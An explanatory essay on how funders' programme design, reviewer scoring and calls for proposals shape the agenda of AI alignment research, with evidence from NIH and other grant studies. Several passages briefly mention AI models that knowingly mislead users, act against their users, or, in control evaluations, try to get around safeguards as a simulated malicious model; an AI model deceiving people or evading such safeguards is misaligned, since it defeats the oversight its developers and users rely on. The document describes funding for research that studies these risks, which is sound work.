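# How funding design shapes the research agenda of AI alignment

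## Who funds alignment research and what a funding programme decides

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, including when those systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and funds research on their risks, describes the goal in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. It warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on stronger ones. Outside the AI companies' own laboratories, a fairly small group of philanthropists, governments and companies funds this research.

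Each funding programme has rules about which topics qualify, who may apply, who decides, how much a grant is worth and what happens when it ends. Together, these rules are the programme's funding design. They matter in any science, but in a field with few funders and no agreed method, one funder's choice of topics or reviewers could shift a noticeable part of the research agenda. The research agenda here means the questions the field works on and the share of effort each one gets.

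### The main approaches

An approach is a family of alignment work with shared assumptions and methods. Five recur in the funders' programmes:

- Interpretability researchers look inside a trained model, at the numbers it computes between question and answer, to work out how it reaches its output. One practical aim is to catch deception: a 2026 call from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, which UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) passed on to the university's scientists, asked for ways to detect models that knowingly mislead their users.
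- Scalable oversight concerns how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot check unaided, for instance by having a second model criticise the first one's answers.
- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Running them is easier than showing that a score predicts behaviour outside the test.
- Theoretical work uses mathematics, economics or physics to find out what one could guarantee about a system. Among the UK AI Security Institute's grantees, economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, and a Stanford group is studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution.
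- Safe-by-design research tries to build a different kind of system instead of correcting a finished one. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.

These are separate bets about where the difficulty lies. If most of the inner workings of large models turn out to be impossible to understand, interpretability research will have helped little, and oversight methods that never look inside may be very useful. The reverse could also happen. So how funders divide their money matters, as well as how much they give.

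### What makes the field young

*A genealogy of AI safety* traces 18 research directions through 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. The field's institutions are much newer than its research. In older sciences, departments and journals keep a line of work going after a funder loses interest. Alignment research has few of either, and many of its researchers work at non-profits that depend on successive grants. The same history finds that funding and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that funding always comes first.

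Researchers also disagree about what counts as progress, partly because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. Funders therefore set some of the standards. In its 2026 call on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences tells applicants that proposals for new tests and benchmarks commonly fail when they lack a credible argument that the test measures what it should. Azoulay and Li (2022) describe a precedent in *Scientific Grant Funding*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up a genetics review panel in 1958. As well as judging proposals, the panel organised symposia and codified the new field's methods, and within 20 years applications had grown about tenfold.

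Many newcomers to the field probably choose their first research topic at about the time they first ask for funding. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of a new fund for small projects, describes many ways of finding and developing people, such as fellowships, courses and research programmes, but much less support for starting organisations that could employ them.

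### The funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of alignment research. It spends mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026 and $352 million in August alone. Those sums cover security and fieldbuilding as well as technical safety research. The closest figure for alignment research itself is over $150 million in grants in 2025, less than half of the wider total for that year. It comes from MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, in which the mentorship programme advertises placements with the foundation's technical team.

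Individual grants have grown as well. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will scale up rigorous alignment research. It has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for "AI control", the design of safeguards meant to work even if a model is acting against its users. For comparison, the largest government-led effort, the Alignment Project, awarded over £27 million (about $36 million) to some 60 projects in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

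*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, gives these amounts for some of the other funders. Many are its own estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Advises large donors, who give most of the money themselves |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse of AI, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
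| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Reducing extinction risk from AI, including efforts to restrict it |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Mostly academic research |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | Small public grants, many by individuals with their own budgets |

Much of this is not alignment research in the narrow sense. Longview, for example, also funds work on nuclear risk, and *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* puts Longview's 2025 giving at over $50 million across all the catastrophic risks it covers. At the small end, the Long-Term Future Fund is closing after making more than 820 grants since 2017. These total just under $35 million, an average of roughly $43,000 each. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with about $1 million.

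Coefficient supplied a little over 70 per cent of the total money on the bulletin's list in 2025 and would supply somewhat more than half in 2026. Those shares are rough because the list counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. Such grants also mean that funders who look separate may not be. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, runs its own grant programme, whose budget comes from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, according to its *Grantmaking* page. FAR.AI's own research draws on the same circle of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the organisation's principal supporters.

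The newest large funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, but that sum also has to cover medical research, jobs and community programmes. That spring Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this work. Only one of the programme's four areas, the safety of models themselves, overlaps with alignment; the others are biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba explains that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving technical alignment, and that the foundation now regards it as one part of the problem. The bulletin's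 estimate of $250 million for the foundation in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how much alignment researchers will receive.

AI companies also give directly, in smaller amounts. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and OpenAI commits $7.5 million to the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. These sums are hard to compare with what the companies spend on their own alignment staff, because OpenAI describes its internal investment as heavy and Zaremba writes of "substantial resources" across the industry, but neither gives an amount.

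Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole, provided that Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned share listings. Stan points out that this would create an awkward situation in which the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies depends on what investors think those companies are worth.

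### The decisions inside a programme

Every funding programme decides six things, whether or not anyone writes them down: which topics it funds, who may apply, who chooses the recipients, how large and long the grants are, what conditions come with them, and what happens when the money runs out.

Azoulay and Li distinguish two ways of choosing topics: "top-down" programmes, in which the funder names a problem and invites proposals, and "bottom-up" ones, in which applicants bring their own. The US energy agency ARPA-E works top-down and once built a programme around high-voltage semiconductor devices. The NIH works mostly bottom-up, sorting the proposals it receives among 178 review panels. Azoulay and Li think a targeted call makes sense when the funder knows what output it wants and can specify it. Alignment fits that test badly because nobody can yet say what a finished solution would look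 like, but targeted calls are still common in the field. Schmidt Sciences ties its call to a research agenda with three aims, though proposals need not match a listed question exactly. Coefficient's staff go further and pitch neglected projects to researchers or help found new organisations. The Transformative AI Fund takes applications from anyone at any time, and expects a good share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for.

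Funders can waste money when they guess wrong about which topics to support. Azoulay and Li cite Alzheimer's research, where for many years the NIH mainly funded work on the hypothesis that a protein fragment called beta-amyloid causes the disease. Work on inflammation and on another protein, tau, received less funding, and drugs based on the amyloid hypothesis then failed repeatedly.

Eligibility rules can exclude a lot of people. Schmidt Sciences accepts universities, national laboratories and non-profits anywhere in the world, but caps indirect costs (the overhead an institution adds for buildings and administration) at 10 per cent, so a university that normally charges more has to cover the difference itself or not apply. FAR.AI has considered only researchers whom established experts nominate, because it lacks the staff to evaluate open applications. This excludes anyone the nominators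 have not met, and a field full of newcomers has many such people.

How quickly a funder can approve grants depends partly on who selects them. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The foundation approved an initial $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Schmidt Sciences uses its own staff together with outside reviewers. One study of NIH review that Azoulay and Li describe found that scientists favoured applicants from their own fields but were also substantially better informed about them. Such bias is a greater problem for alignment funders, because people who know an approach well enough to judge it have often built their careers on it.

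A grant's size and length determine what kind of work is possible. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to be under $150,000, enough for one person or a pilot project. Schmidt Sciences offers grants lasting one to three years, with up to $1 million in its lower tier and from $1 million to over $5 million in its upper tier. It says it is most interested in the upper tier, a preference that favours teams already able to spend millions.

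Conditions are everything the grantee has to do or accept in return. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes fairly close supervision for its Challenge Fund, which awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project. A sponsor at the institute works with shortlisted applicants on their proposals before the final decision. The institute then normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones. A small non-profit without reserves might struggle with payment in arrears, and a researcher whose first idea fails in the second month would have to explain that in a report. Other funders offer help in kind. Schmidt Sciences provides computing time and engineering support, while Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The credits suit projects that need to train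 a model.

Renewal is the easiest of the six to overlook. Most American life-science laboratories depend on renewing NIH grants every three to five years, and Azoulay and Li warn that renewing grants by publication count can push scientists towards safe projects from the start. In alignment, it is often uncertain whether the programme itself will survive. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project's first grantees, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. According to the project's page, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely. Coefficient, by contrast, has renewed its support for the research group Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four.

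### Treatment effects and selection effects

A programme's rules can change a field in two ways that are easy to confuse. For example, a field might have 40 researchers, 20 in interpretability and 20 in theory, when a foundation offers ten grants for interpretability.

Suppose a field has 40 researchers, 20 of whom work on interpretability, and a funder awards ten grants for interpretability. If ten theorists win the grants and switch topics, 30 of the 40 researchers work on interpretability. This is a treatment effect, because the money changed what its recipients work on. Suppose instead that all ten grants go to people already doing interpretability, while ten theorists find no support and leave for other jobs. Interpretability's share of the field still rises from half to two thirds (20 of the remaining 30), although nobody switched topics. This is a selection effect, a change that comes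 from who applies, who wins and who stays.

In both cases, someone who looked only at the grantees would see ten people publishing on interpretability. They would see the same in a third case, where the winners already worked on the topic, the theorists stayed, and the grants did not change the balance of the field. Azoulay and Li make a related point about a scientist who, two years after winning a grant, has trained three students and published ten more articles. To learn what the grant did, one has to compare that scientist with similar scientists who did not get it. To learn how grants affect research agendas, one also needs to know what the grantees worked on beforehand and where the unsuccessful applicants went.

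That comparison is harder to make in alignment than in medicine. With so few funders, a researcher rejected by one programme may get money from another with much the same priorities, or take a job at an AI company. Either way, that person's work no longer shows what an unfunded researcher would have done. The difference still matters for policy, because a later call for theory might bring back theorists whom an earlier call drew into interpretability, but it will not reach those who left the field, and the funder will have to pay to train their replacements.

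## How calls for proposals move researchers to a topic

Researchers who see a targeted call weigh the funding they might win against the difficulty of changing direction. Some apply, reviewers choose a few, and the winners do work that may or may not be close to what the funder wanted. A call can fail to move researchers to the topic at several points. For example, only people who already study the topic may apply, or the winners may return to their old questions once they have the money.

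### Targeted calls at the NIH

*The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the Harvard economist Kyle Myers, studies how calls for proposals move researchers to a topic at the NIH. Besides grants for which scientists propose their own topics, the agency issues calls on narrow subjects such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each call sets aside roughly $2–3 million, according to Myers's short account of the study, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*. Myers collected records of the scientists who applied to these calls and to other NIH grants, and of their publications before and after. He then matched the calls with about 140,000 scientists who could have applied, which gave 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. The scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800.

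To measure how far a call lay from a scientist's past work, Myers used the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical papers. The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* sets out the formula. For two documents a and b,

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j)).

The sum runs over all topics j. Here f(j) is how common the topic is in the whole literature, and λ(j, x) grows with the number of times the topic comes up in document x. Two documents score highly when the same rare topics come up often in both. For example, the score rises little if both mention DNA, but a lot if both mention the same obscure virus.

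Myers used scientists' decisions to apply, rather than their own estimates, to infer how much money it would take for them to change direction. If a scientist is equally likely to apply to a small call close to her past work and to a much larger call further away, the extra money in the larger call offsets the extra distance. Across millions of pairs of scientists and calls, Myers estimated how much the chance of applying rises with the money on offer and with the call's similarity to the scientist's past work. The ratio of these two estimates shows how much more money a call must offer to make up for being less similar.

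A generous call on a popular topic also attracts more rivals, and scientists take that into account when deciding whether to apply. Nobody records how many rivals a scientist expected, so Myers estimated the number by predicting each scientist's chance of applying, based on their similarity to the call and the call's features, and adding up the predictions for all the other scientists. This works only if one scientist's closeness to a topic affects another's decision to apply solely through competition.

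A call's similarity to a scientist's past work affected applications far more than the money it offered. The average chance of an application was 0.055 per cent. In one version of the estimate, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised that chance by 0.175 percentage points, while a call with one standard deviation more money raised it by 0.041 points. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Most applicants to a call are therefore likely to have already been working close to its topic.

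Myers estimates that a scientist would need an expected award of about $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent. The expected award accounts for the chance of losing, so a scientist with even odds would need a grant of about $8 million. The average award in his data was about $1.9 million over its whole life. Scientists need this much partly because single pieces of laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000. The rest of the amount reflects their specialised knowledge and their own preferences about what to study.

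Since scientists often make changes of this size, many of them must have reasons other than money or find switching easier than average. The estimate may also be somewhat high. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. If scientists avoid those areas because they find them unpromising, part of the $4 million compensates them for the topic rather than for the trouble of switching.

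Myers also tested what happens after the award. NIH review panels score proposals by scientific field, but the money comes from institutes that mostly cover particular diseases and have their own budgets. A proposal can therefore win at one institute while an equally good one loses at another with less money. Myers used these budget differences to separate the effect of winning from the quality of the proposal, in 4,949 applications to targeted calls and 29,488 ordinary applications. Winners of targeted grants published more than comparable applicants who lost, and the winners' papers were closer to the objectives of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

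The NIH got a temporary treatment effect, and paid extra for it: targeted grants were about 8 per cent larger than ordinary ones in the same research area and year. Myers thinks the additional cost may still have been worthwhile, since the scientists who pursued these grants were more productive. That benefit comes from who applied and would exist even if nobody had changed topic.

### The losers may move too

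*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) casts doubt on how much the grants themselves move researchers to a topic. Mancuso and Broström examined 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research held between 2011 and 2018. The calls drew 1,234 applications and led to 152 grants. They compared the text of each call with the text of its applicants' papers from five years before the call to five years after. They did the same for Swedish scientists in the same fields who had not applied, matched to the applicants on seniority, publications and earlier similarity to the call.

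Applicants moved towards the topic by about 0.12 standard deviations more than non-applicants. However, unsuccessful applicants moved almost as far as the winners, and Mancuso and Broström found no significant difference between the two groups. They suggest that the shift comes from writing the proposal, which gives scientists new ideas and collaborators, and that unsuccessful applicants find the money elsewhere. The winners may also have had little reason to stay on topic, because their contracts did not require it.

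Another explanation is that researchers apply when they already plan to move. Mancuso and Broström found no sign of a shift before the calls, but papers appear long after researchers make plans, so the applicants may still have been planning to move. With only 152 winners, the study could also easily miss a modest effect of the grant. Myers had many more applications and a better way of comparing winners with losers, so his evidence that grants redirect research for a few years is probably stronger. Still, if the Swedish foundation had looked only at its winners, it would have credited its grants with a shift that the losers made too.

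Some related evidence comes from other kinds of funding. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) found little sign that narrowly missing a grant changed the research direction of young biomedical scientists over the next ten years, although those scientists had proposed their own directions. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared EU and NIH programmes and found that strategic funding clearly changed which projects won support but had less effect on the resulting publications. A list of grants on a topic therefore tends to overstate how much the research has moved.

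### What two alignment calls ask for

In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Its staff listed 21 research areas and put a dagger beside three for which they would set a high bar. They starred their eight favourites and advised anyone choosing between areas to pick a starred one. Half of the starred areas were in adversarial research, in which one team tries to make a model behave safely and another tries to break it.

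Open Philanthropy's call set a high bar for proposals on more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new ways of aligning superintelligent systems. Yet the funder thought it quite possible that no existing approach would be enough for such systems. The high bar is understandable because speculative proposals are hard to judge, but it also gives researchers with unusual ideas a reason to submit something more familiar.

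Open Philanthropy said that its list of research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew, and it did not claim that these were objectively the most important. Proposals on other topics could win funding, but they had lower priority. If Myers is right that scientists mostly apply to calls close to their past work, a list based on what the evaluators know will tend to attract researchers who know the same areas.

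The foundation was also fairly specific about methods. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, sets out eligibility criteria and suggests projects. A "control evaluation", for example, needed realistic and valuable tasks, a team designing safeguards, and a second team playing a malicious model that tries to get around them. Applicants studying jailbreaks (inputs that make a model break its developer's rules) had to look for cases where the model competently pursues a forbidden goal. Cases where the model gets confused did not count, because Open Philanthropy expected those to disappear as models improve. Applicants who followed the guide therefore adopted the foundation's view of which failures matter as well as its choice of topic.

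A detailed call for proposals can also steer researchers away from a crowded method. In one area of interpretability, Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, because sparse autoencoders were already the most studied approach.

Schmidt Sciences drew firmer boundaries in its 2026 call. The call's three aims are to understand and forecast misaligned behaviour, to develop tests and fixes that still work in new situations, and to oversee systems that are more capable than their supervisors or that interact with one another. The agenda behind the call, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), ends with a list of topics the foundation will not consider, including governance, watermarking, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and projects only about interpretability.

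Interpretability researchers can apply instead to Schmidt Sciences' separate pilot on deceptive models, whose *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers between $300,000 and $1 million. An interpretability team that wants $3 million would have to apply its methods to one of the main call's questions. Schmidt Sciences also wants to change how researchers study scalable oversight. It observes that most of this research has been theoretical and hopes to encourage experiments, now that models are capable enough for them.

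The two foundations treat several topics quite differently:

| Topic | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A favourite, if the model competently pursues a forbidden goal | Out of scope without a link to the basic science of robustness |
| Interpretability | Several areas, with a star for practical uses | Out of scope on its own; separate pilot |
| Scalable oversight | Mainly as something to stress-test | A central aim, with an emphasis on experiments |
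| Groups of interacting AI systems | No area of its own | Part of the third aim |
| New kinds of AI system | High bar | No section of its own |

A jailbreak specialist could have found one foundation eager to fund them in 2025 and been ineligible for another foundation's money a year later. Such differences protect a field from one funder's mistakes, as long as the calls overlap in time and researchers can wait for the right one. Neither foundation's call covered much safe-by-design research.

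The application rules also affect which researchers can switch to a topic. Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words at first and aimed to reply within two weeks. It welcomed people who had "barely thought about" the topics and would pay for anything from access to models to a new research institute, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. Schmidt Sciences prefers collaborations between several laboratories, and for its larger grants gives priority to projects that are the lead investigator's main focus. That priority makes sense for ambitious projects, but it makes the larger grants a poor fit for an established scientist who wants to try alignment research on the side.

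Schmidt Sciences usually funds long projects through a series of one-year gifts, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Each new gift depends on progress towards the goals in the original proposal, so winners probably have less freedom to change topic than the Swedish winners did, at least until the money ends.

### Why newcomers may respond differently

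The $4 million estimate is for scientists with laboratories and long specialised training. Alignment researchers mostly need computing power and access to models, and much of the skill used to run experiments on a language model carries over to evaluations, interpretability or oversight. Newcomers also have no earlier alignment topic to give up. A call therefore probably affects newcomers' choice of topic more than veterans', though this is a tentative inference from the differences between the two fields. Open Philanthropy reports seeing many researchers switch into safety and do good work, but a funder mostly hears about the switches that succeeded.

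Newcomers who switch fields face some disadvantages, at least in universities. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American university, where 38.5 per cent of applicants were changing field. Among applicants with similar records, the average change of field was associated with a 5.3 per cent lower chance of admission. Those who enrolled also took longer to graduate, though they published about as much as other students and were cited about as often. Before adjusting for grades and other differences, the admission penalty was about as large for short moves, such as from electrical engineering to computer science, as for long ones.

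These admission penalties are small next to the costs Myers estimated, although admission chances and research dollars are hard to compare. The penalties also depend partly on how selectors treat outsiders, which a funder can change. Xiang and colleagues found tentative evidence that a recommendation from someone in the new field removed about three quarters of the admission penalty. A nomination-only programme like FAR.AI's could therefore make switching hard even for people whose skills carry over easily.

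The effects of a call may also last longer or shorter in alignment than in biology. When an NIH grant ends, a biologist can apply for ordinary funding and return to an old topic. A newcomer to alignment has no old topic in the field to return to, and so may stay with the first one. The newcomer may instead leave the field, especially after a short grant. Open Philanthropy expected its single-project grants to last between six months and two years.

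The effect on unsuccessful applicants is harder to guess. If the Swedish applicants who were turned down changed topics because of the work they put into their proposals, a 300-word expression of interest should have a smaller effect. Mancuso and Broström did find a somewhat larger shift among applicants whose proposals reached external review. But Open Philanthropy's guide covers the literature and lists possible projects in each area, so it might redirect readers who never apply.

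Alignment funders already hold much of the data needed to check these claims, but they would have to give researchers the names, proposals and scores of all applicants, including those they rejected. Researchers could then compare the text of the call with the papers each applicant published in the five years before and after it, separate newcomers from people who had already published on alignment, and trace those who left the field. If calls mainly influence newcomers, the difference in topics between winners and equally rated losers should be larger among newcomers than among those who had already published on alignment.

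Several funders would need to pool their records to have enough grants to study. Schmidt Sciences funded 27 projects in its first round, according to its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), and even the 152 Swedish grants may have been too few to detect a modest effect. An easier test would use only public information and check whether the number of papers on Open Philanthropy's starred topics grew faster after the call than the number on its unmarked ones. It would need data from several years before the call, because the foundation may have starred topics that were already growing.

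## How reviewers treat risky proposals, and the alternatives to averaging scores

Most public funders ask experts to score proposals, then average the scores. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes the process at the NIH. Two to five reviewers read a proposal closely and score it from 1 (the best) to 9. A panel of about 20 people then discusses it, and the members give overall scores. Staff average these scores, and the funding institute funds proposals in order of average score until its budget runs out. Institutes depart from that order about 5 per cent of the time.

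An average hides how much the reviewers disagreed. Suppose five reviewers score four alignment proposals, this time with 9 as the best score:

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend a popular benchmark | 6, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Repeat an interpretability result on a new model | 6, 6, 6, 5, 6 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Develop a new theory of how models form goals | 9, 9, 2, 3, 5 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
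| Build an unfamiliar kind of AI system | 9, 5, 4, 4, 5 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it is high when reviewers disagree. A funder with money for two grants would choose the benchmark and the repeated experiment, which no reviewer scored above 7, over the theory, which two of the five reviewers gave the top score.

That is a mistake if the two reviewers who gave 9s understood something the others missed, because averaging discards most of what they knew. If the 9s came from luck or generosity, averaging corrects for them.

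### Evidence that panels penalise risk

Scientists often complain that peer review punishes risky research, but the complaint is hard to check because the NIH does not release the proposals it rejects. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines renewals instead, using 103,164 funding cycles of the R01, the standard grant for an independent biomedical laboratory, between 1980 and 2015. About 45 per cent of these cycles led to a renewal. The study uses four measures of each cycle's risk, based on the papers it produced, and compares scientists of similar age, record and institution whose proposals went to the same panels.

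| Kind of risk | How they measured it | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results | Gap in citation rank between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the work but ignore the sources it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs new to the scientist in the past five years | 6.9 points lower |
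| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that no other grant before the same panel used | 4.0 points lower |

The penalty for pivoting was about as large when the scientist had announced the change of direction in the original proposal and the panel had agreed to fund it. A funder could therefore use a targeted call to pay scientists to change topic, and its reviewers could then penalize them for it at renewal. On most measures, the penalty was also larger for scientists on their first R01 and smaller for members of the US National Academies. The larger penalty for scientists on their first R01 is worrying for alignment research, where many applicants are new.

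Panels rewarded novelty about as much as they penalised risk, and Azoulay and Greenblatt explain how a proposal can have one without the other. The idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers contradicted decades of medical opinion, but its proponents could test it fairly simply. Judah Folkman's early work on the growth of blood vessels in cancer was so uncertain, and so hard to build on, that few scientists took it up for more than a decade. By then, follow-up work may no longer have counted as novel. A funder that says it wants new ideas may therefore still avoid the ones most likely to fail.

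Some penalty for risk could be sensible, since many risky projects fail. To see whether panels penalize risk too much, Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at what renewed grants went on to produce. Companies' patents cited the riskier grants more often, as one would expect if panels held risky work to a higher standard. But on the extreme-results measure, this pattern reversed once they accounted for how productive the grant had been before renewal.

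These results are associations, and Azoulay and Greenblatt do not claim that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates. Some scientists may never have applied for renewal. The extreme-results measure is also hard to interpret, because a grant scores highly on it partly by producing papers that hardly anyone cites, which a panel might reasonably see as poor work. Controlling for the number and quality of the papers reduced the penalty in some cases but did not eliminate it. More broadly, all such evidence on the NIH relies on indirect measures of risk and on proposals that won funding, according to a 2023 essay from the think tank Brookings.

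Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided the second of these problems by running their own competition with an American medical school, which invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease and received 150. The school recruited 142 of its own researchers as evaluators, including many who had never published on the disease, and randomly assigned each 15 proposals. The evaluators scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how others had scored them.

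Evaluators scored the proposals closest to their own research about one point lower than the most distant ones. They also gave lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals, although proposals with a little novelty did better than those with almost none. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more of the flaws in familiar work, and that evaluators give very novel ideas lower scores because they try to understand them using knowledge that does not fit. The effect of distance is fairly secure because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random. The effect of novelty is less certain because novelty can't be assigned at random, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the most novel proposals were worse on average.

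The experiment seems to contradict the finding that NIH panels reward novelty. One likely reason is that scientists seeking to renew a grant can show that a new idea has already produced papers, while the medical school's evaluators saw only untested ideas. The experiment also seems to conflict with the earlier NIH evidence that reviewers favour applicants from their own fields. Those reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in a committee, so loyalty to colleagues may have outweighed their tendency to find flaws.

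### Why honest reviewers may undervalue a dissenter's experiment

Reviewers need not be timid or biased for a panel to discourage unusual questions. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, compare the review of proposals with the review of finished papers in a mathematical model. They value an experiment by how much it is likely to change people's beliefs:

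value = Σ (probability of each result) × (value of the change in beliefs that it causes).

The sum runs over all possible results. People who disagree about the probabilities will also disagree about what the experiment is worth, even if they agree on how to run it.

Gross and Bergstrom imagine a test that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In their example, 70 per cent of the field is certain there is none, and the other 30 per cent is certain there is. Changing a person's mind is worth 1, and confirming what they already believe is worth 0. A scientist who believes in Martian life expects the test to change the minds of 70 per cent of the field, so she values it at 0.7.

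To pay for the test, she has to convince reviewers who do not share her view. The 70 per cent who are sure that Mars is lifeless expect the test to change the minds of only the other 30 per cent, so they value it at 0.3. The reviewers who agree with her value it at 0.7. The average over the field is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

If the reviewers care only about what they will learn, the proposal's value falls to zero, because each of them is already certain of the answer. The reviewers of the researcher's paper can see the results, and if she was right, 70 per cent of them learn something important.

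Few alignment researchers are as certain as the people in this example, but some disagreements in the field are similar. A reviewer who is confident that nobody will ever understand the inner workings of a large model will see little point in funding a test of whether it is possible, and one who is confident that somebody will may also think the test unnecessary.

### Scientists' own taste for disagreement

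Carson and colleagues asked whether scientists would choose grants the way the NIH does. They showed 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants the titles of real projects, with abstracts they could open. Each project came with 30 invented review scores and the average and spread of those scores. Participants ranked the projects, four at a time, in the order they would fund them.

The average score mattered most, but the researchers also preferred projects that divided the reviewers. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower for one extra unit of variance. By that rule, the theory in the first table would beat the benchmark, because its average is 0.6 points lower but its variance is about 8.5 higher, which is worth 0.85 points. The preference was strongest among researchers whose own work was closest to the project, and those furthest away hardly cared about disagreement.

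Carson and colleagues estimate that using these preferences to rank proposals would change about 5 per cent of funding decisions, or 10 per cent with the preferences of the closest experts. In a separate experiment, they asked 250 other researchers to choose four projects out of ten, then told them to drop one because of a budget cut. The dropped project tended to have a lower average score and more disagreement than the three they kept. Divisive projects may therefore be dropped first when money is short.

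The grants were imaginary, and only about 9 per cent of the scientists whom Carson and colleagues contacted completed the experiments. The main gap is that the experiments measure scientists' preferences, so they cannot show whether projects that divide reviewers turn out better. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of working papers, released its evaluations of the study in May 2025. *Evaluation 2 of "Choose Your Moments"* (Hutchins, 2025) calls the study interesting, and *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Hutchins, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, 2025) includes a brief response from Graff Zivin.

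Brookings sorts the proposed remedies into special programmes for risky research and changes to peer review itself. The NIH already has such programmes, but in 2021 they accounted for only 1.4 per cent of comparable awards, according to Azoulay and Greenblatt. Longer grants that allow for failure are another option, but the choice of proposals would still matter.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers check proposals for quality, and the funder draws the winners at random from those that pass. If all four proposals in the first table passed and the funder drew two, the theory proposal's chance of being funded would rise from zero to 50%.

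The main argument for a lottery is that luck already decides many grants. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) collects much of the evidence. Graves and colleagues used the scores from an Australian competition to simulate the results with other reviewers. In these simulations, 59 per cent of the 620 winners sometimes lost, and only 9 per cent of all 2,705 applications always won. Discussion may not help much. When two panels scored the same 65 proposals, their scores after meeting agreed no better than the simple averages of their members' earlier scores.

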